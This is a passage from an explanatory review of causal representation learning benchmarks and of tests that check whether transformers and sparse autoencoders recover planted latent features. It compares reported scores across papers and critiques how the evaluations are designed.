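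A learner that recovered the three free latents perfectly, with no information in its other outputs, would therefore have an MCC of 3/7, or 0.43. Cylinder Spring has three free latents out of five and Light Refraction has two out of three, so the same calculation gives 0.60 and 0.67. Sufficient Change scored close to the calculated value in every scene. That may be a coincidence, because mixtures of latents can produce the same averages. The correlation for each latent would show whether it recovered only the free ones. The supervised encoder doesn't reveal this problem, because it is trained on labels for all seven latents.

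A high R² with a low MCC therefore doesn't prove that a method mixed the latents. Mechanism Sparsity is a clearer failure, since its R² of 0.32 means it lost most of the information. This method requires sparse causal graphs, and Chen and colleagues point out that they hadn't made theirs sparse.

The training task also matters. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) kept the causal constraints fixed and varied the task trained alongside them. In one of its two comparisons on CausalVerse, contrastive learning reached an MCC of 0.36 and a clustering-based task reached 0.16. In the other, the scores were 0.62 and 0.48.

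### Videos of falling objects and robots

Chen and colleagues used videos of a falling object and of a robot arm to test five methods that rely on time or labels. The methods had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25 and an R² between 0.49 and 0.65. They suggest that the falling object was hard to track because it was small. Their table has no supervised score for the videos, so the first diagnostic question is still open there.

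The structure may also be too weak. The falling scene has no random noise: the object's speed increases by a fixed amount at each step, and its horizontal position stays the same. Most of the theorems on transitions need the next state to vary randomly given the previous one. A designer could add random gusts of wind to the scene and see whether the scores rise.

*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) re-ran three of these methods on CausalVerse's falling objects.

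| Method | MCC, Chen and colleagues | MCC, 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| IDOL | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| CaRiNG | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| TDRL | 0.20 | 0.29 |

All three still scored far below 1, but CaRiNG fell from second place to last. Small differences between methods at this level are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

### Fewer domains, wrong labels and enough domains

The image scenes had only four domains (groups of images with different labels). By the 2n + 1 rule for labels, four domains are enough for Sufficient Change to separate only one changing latent.

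Chen and colleagues used the pictures of people to test the role of labels, treating the four indoor settings as domains. They report that Sufficient Change did slightly worse with one setting than with four, with an MCC of 0.32, and worse still with wrong labels. Its average MCC over the three conditions was 0.26.

With wrong labels, its R² was −6.77. A value this negative means the regression used for scoring made very inaccurate predictions on new images. It doesn't measure how much information the representation lost, because a representation with no information would have an R² near 0.

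The supervised encoder had an average MCC of 0.89 and R² of 0.65 in this experiment. Chen and colleagues describe its performance as stable, but it was well below the 0.99 from the physical scenes. The people have 19 latents, and some are probably hard to see in the pictures, so it is fairer to compare an unsupervised method here with an MCC of 0.89 than with 1.

Removing three settings may have had little effect because, according to the paper, changing the setting swaps the background and lighting but leaves the factors that generate the person unchanged. If so, the label changes the mixing function and not the distribution of the person's latents, and the theorems on labels give no reason to expect it to help. Gravity is a better label for the falling object because it changes how the object moves. Chen and colleagues suggest using half, normal and one and a half times the Earth's gravity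 as three domains.

They also made a new version of Cylinder Spring with 40,040 images and enough domains for Sufficient Change, and its MCC rose clearly. *Causality meets reality*, an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the authors work, calls this "a clean vindication" of the mathematics. The result supports the theory, but the new domains may also have made the images more varied, which might help for other reasons. Training on the same images with shuffled labels would show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

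More data can't always replace better structure, such as interventions. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared extra interventions with an equal number of extra ordinary observations in a simulated chain of dominoes. The learner recovered the causal graph with the extra interventions, but couldn't determine the direction of six links with the extra observations. It was trained with labels for the true states, so this result concerns only recovering the links between latents, not the latents themselves.

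### Why success on one benchmark doesn't transfer

The light tunnel tests whether a method can cope with a real camera and real sensors. Because the system is simple, a method that fails there may also fail on harder systems, but Gamella and colleagues stress that success there would not guarantee success elsewhere. The tunnel can't test assumptions about how latents cause one another in nature, because a computer program chose the causal links between its latents.

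CausalVerse has moving objects, several camera angles and many more latents. Researchers can change its labels, interventions and causal links, so they can switch one assumption on or off and measure the effect. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the images lack natural noise, such as variation between sensors.

A method that scores well on rendered images can fail on real ones. The contrastive method's MCC was 0.89 on simulated images of the tunnel and 0.285 on real ones, with inputs sampled in the same way. A method that passed the real tunnel test could also fail on CausalVerse, because the tunnel test only requires it to separate five inputs in a scene where nothing moves except two filters.

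Low scores on the two benchmarks can also have different causes. The tunnel data included an intervention on every input, as the contrastive method's theorem requires, so noise is the most likely cause there. Chen and colleagues did not design their scenes to meet the method's assumptions, and they treat it as a block-recovery method. Its average MCC of 0.43 on CausalVerse is therefore weak evidence of how it handles noise.

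A paper can use one of these benchmarks without passing its recovery test. *CIDER-FM* (2026) used the tunnel's simulator to choose which measurements to give a model, then predicted real light-sensor readings from the LED settings. The model received those settings as inputs, so it didn't have to discover them.

To combine the strengths of both benchmarks, a designer could add flicker and camera noise to CausalVerse images, using the tunnel's public recordings to set realistic levels. Raising the noise step by step would show when each method stops working, and repeating the supervised check at each level would show whether the latents are still visible.

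## Testing transformers and interpretability tools on planted latents

Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and any latents they recover are a by-product. To study this, a designer can plant latents in artificial sequences, train a transformer to predict the next token in those sequences, and look for the latents in its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

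### Five processes behind one token

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel. Three are Mess3 processes, which each have three hidden states. At each step, a Mess3 process keeps its state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.15 each. It then emits one of three symbols, which matches the new state with probability 0.6. The other two, called Bloch Walks, emit one of four symbols and have a state borrowed from quantum physics.

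Each combination of the five symbols is one token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer's input is only the token's number, which doesn't show that the token stands for five symbols.

The tokens never fully reveal the hidden states, so an optimal predictor tracks the probability of each state. For a Mess3 process, these are three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough, and a Bloch Walk also needs two. A factored code, which tracks each of the five processes separately, therefore has 10 dimensions, while a joint code, which can also represent correlations between the processes, has 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

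The factored code loses information when the tokens so far make the states of different processes dependent on each other. In a smaller example, two processes have two states each, A and B, and the tokens so far imply that the processes are in the same state but not which one. The joint code gives probability ½ to AA and ½ to BB. The factored code records only that each process is equally likely to be in A or B, which would also be true if the processes were unrelated.

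The factored code loses nothing if the beliefs start out independent and each token updates the belief about each process separately. In matrix form, the update for token x must be a tensor product with one factor per process:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T₅(x).

The processes are then conditionally independent given the tokens, but they may still influence one another. In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, and the symbol from each one determined the rules for the next. That symbol can be read from the token, so a predictor can identify which rules applied and update its belief about each process separately.

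Linear regression on the trained transformer's activations accurately recovered the beliefs about all five processes. The activations needed 11 dimensions for 95% of their variance, compared with 10 for the factored code and 135 for the joint code. The main model was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint code, but a 480-dimensional model had enough room and still used about as few dimensions. The activations for the chain of dependent processes also needed about 10 dimensions.

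Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, but less sharply. A network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, and one with 64 needed about 16.

### What the subspaces establish

In the experiment with independent processes, the planted structure is temporal, and each process has its own dynamics. Every Mess3 symbol has a long-run frequency of 1/3 and every Bloch Walk symbol 1/4, so all 432 tokens are equally common. Shuffling the tokens as a matched control would destroy their order, which is the only evidence of the processes, so any way of dividing each token into five symbols would fit equally well.

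Shai and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that belongs to each process:

1. Fix the symbols of four processes, vary the fifth, and record the trained model's activations.
2. Subtract the average activation, which removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
3. Repeat this for many choices of the fixed symbols, and find the main directions in which the activations vary.

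The five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so their subspaces shared few directions. These counts can't show that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, although the researchers treat them as a sign of it. Two lines that cross at 45 degrees span two dimensions, just as perpendicular lines do. A direct measure of overlap gives better evidence, and it fell markedly during training for the first two directions of each process.

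This is closer to block recovery than to componentwise recovery. The belief about one process occupies a plane, and the analysis doesn't show that any single direction in that plane is meaningful by itself. Block recovery would be enough for a test of natural latents, which are also defined only up to an invertible relabelling. But the planes represent beliefs about the hidden states rather than the states themselves.

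The prediction task doesn't explain the orthogonality either. Apart from a normalisation step, the transformer's last layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so it could undo a linear mixing of the five planes and make the same predictions. The orthogonal arrangement probably comes from the architecture or the training. The evidence for orthogonality also covers only independent processes, because the method can't vary one process alone in the chain. Shai and colleagues propose regression for such cases, but point out that beliefs can be easy to read out even if their subspaces overlap.

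### Factoring first and expanding later

To test whether transformers are biased toward the factored code, Shai and colleagues made that code inaccurate by replacing each token, with probability ε, with a random one. If one symbol in a token is surprising, the whole token is more likely to be random, so the other four symbols are less reliable too. This makes the beliefs about the five processes correlated, and only the joint code can represent that correlation.

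At every noise level from 0 to 0.5, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to 10 dimensions at noise levels up to 0.05 and gradually expanded at higher levels. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factored codes, even when these codes make predictions worse.

The result fits that conclusion, but it is based on the number of dimensions the activations use, not on the overlap between subspaces. Even without noise, the activations briefly used fewer dimensions than the factored code needs, so a low count early in training doesn't prove that the activations are factored. The models might also learn the separate beliefs first simply because they improve predictions most. Varying one process at a time in the noisy models, at several points in training, would show whether the early dimensions divide by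 process.

### Structure for the learner and structure for the evaluator

Sequences that vary one process at a time resemble the paired data used to train Ada-GVAE, but here only the evaluator used them. The transformer learned from sequences in which all five processes changed together. Sequences that vary one process can show what a model has recovered, but not how it did so.

On a testbed's reporting sheet, they belong with what only the evaluator sees.

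### Sparse autoencoders on planted features

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the latents of real language models. An SAE approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature, such as "legal text". The dictionary can contain more directions than the activations have dimensions.

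SAEs rely on linear mixing and sparse latents instead of pairs, time or labels. The classical ICA theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires as many observed dimensions as latents. SAEs may also be a poor fit for the beliefs in the transformer experiment, because both dimensions of a belief vary almost all the time. Shai and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some SAE latents are active so often.

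In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a test in which the SAE's assumption that features are linear directions is true. They planted 16,384 features as directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features form trees in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is.

They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each and treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature. The best type had an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Supervised classifiers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their directions one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers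 packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovering the features.

The benchmark also reports an "MCC", but this compares the SAE's directions with the true ones, not the values of the latents. It leaves out unmatched features, so an SAE that found a quarter of the features perfectly and missed the rest would score 1.

An SAE with too few latents may merge features, so a shortage of latents could explain some of its errors. To avoid this shortage, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their SAEs 3,200 latents for 3,200 features. They also matched the average number of active latents to the true number of active features, 20.

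When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, though they explained about two thirds of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data were sufficient, so the other three must have failed because of their design or training. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The rarest features appeared about three times in a million samples, so some may have been missed because there were too few examples.

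### Do the usual scores track true quality?

SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on real language models, has to rely on indirect scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the planted features to check three of them:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on a small number of latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for one concept and checks whether only the classifier for that concept gets worse.
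- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off the latents linked to a misleading cue and measures how much a biased classifier improves.

The table shows how well each score's ranking of SAEs agreed with their ranking by true quality, which is measured by how well the learned directions match the planted ones. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Score | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
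|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row is for concepts that combine two or three features. At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR gave an SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the metric looks acceptable at that setting. On a real language model, the scores from both TPP and SCR with 500 latents got worse as the SAEs trained. Chanin advises against using either metric.

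A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable score overall, but it separated similar SAEs poorly. Across four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than random variation, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores another way, by training SAEs on a real language model with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values. In their main comparison, each SAE direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). They scored about the same on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

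However, these SAEs were less restricted than the word "random" suggests. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that started at right angles to a feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. SAEs with completely fixed directions, a stricter comparison, matched an ordinary SAE on sparse probing at one setting (0.70 each) but scored only 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, against 0.72–0.74. They also reconstructed the activations much worse. A good sparse probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, while causal editing detects some of the difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

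### Image pairs that only the evaluator sees

Changing one attribute of an image gives a more direct test of what a latent represents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to make two sets of image pairs. The synCUB pairs change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and the synCOCO pairs remove one kind of object from a scene.

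The SAEs were trained on representations of ordinary photographs from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, not on these pairs. The researchers then used human annotations to match each attribute with up to three latents. Their TAPAScore measures whether the latents for an added attribute switch on and those for a removed attribute switch off. It was near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations. A common measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones.

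Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A latent can match an attribute across a collection of photographs without representing it, for example by responding to a species that usually has a spotted breast.

An image editor can change more than intended, so the researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

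### Using token order to find a language model's latents

Ordinary SAEs treat each token's activations separately and so ignore time. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add it through a linear model:

xₜ = Azₜ, with zₜ = Bzₜ₋₁ + Mzₜ + noise.

Here x is the activation vector and z contains the latents. B describes influences from the previous token, and M describes influences within the same token, which cannot form loops. The model can also include influences from earlier tokens. The learner reconstructs the activations using as few influences as possible. According to the theorem, this recovers each latent up to order and scale if the influences are sparse and the distribution of the latents varies enough with earlier states.

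As stated, the second condition can't hold in a model with one-step delays, because it requires the state at t − 2 to affect the distribution of zₜ even when zₜ₋₁ is known. Part of the problem can be solved without this condition. If there are as many activation dimensions as latents, regressing each activation vector on the previous one leaves a linear mixture of the noise terms, which ICA can separate if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Working out how the noise terms combine into latents would still require an argument from sparsity.

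In simulations with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the method had an MCC of about 0.9, while an earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. The simulations support the method when its linear model is true, but they don't support the theorem as stated.

The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. In legal texts, the method found that a latent for "appeals" tends to precede one for "affirmed". To measure how clearly such links stood out, Song and colleagues divided the strength of the top link by the standard deviation of all link strengths. This ratio was 19.95 for legal text, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary SAE followed by regression. But the method penalises nonzero links, which shrinks the standard deviation and can raise the ratio by itself.

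On SAEBench, the method performed about as well as ordinary SAEs. It led by 0.006 on automated interpretability, less than the 0.016 difference that Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison on another SAE. The main examples also use 3,072 latents for a model with 768 dimensions, so neither the theorem nor the ICA argument would cover them. A direct test would be to plant linked features in sequences of activations, with more features than dimensions, and compare the results with the activations in their original order and shuffled.

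### Why different models might learn the same latents

Reizinger and colleagues argue that identifiability theory can explain why different models often learn similar representations. If two models each recover the same latents up to an invertible linear map, each model's representation is a linear function of the other's. They cite a theorem that guarantees such recovery for ordinary classifiers that minimise cross-entropy, under certain assumptions about the data. Language models minimise the same loss when they predict tokens. They suggest that many training objectives lead to similar representations because these objectives are different forms of cross-entropy.

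They also describe how far the theory is from practice. SimCLR, a popular contrastive method, provably recovers latents that are spread evenly over a sphere if the views vary equally in all directions around the original. The large crops that the method needs in practice don't vary this way. A later theorem allows some latents to vary more than others, but it doesn't explain why networks sometimes lose latents altogether, or why an earlier layer often works better than the last one. The theory also offers little guidance on batch size or architecture. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the representations are often but not always similar.

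The transformer experiment shows some of these limits. Linear recovery would explain why two transformers' beliefs about the five processes are linearly related, but not why each transformer represents those beliefs in nearly orthogonal subspaces, or why it appears to factor them before it has learned to predict well.

SAEs trained on two models may find different features even if the models agree up to a linear map, because SAEs can disagree even when the underlying representation is identical. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain the same SAE on the same data with a different random seed.
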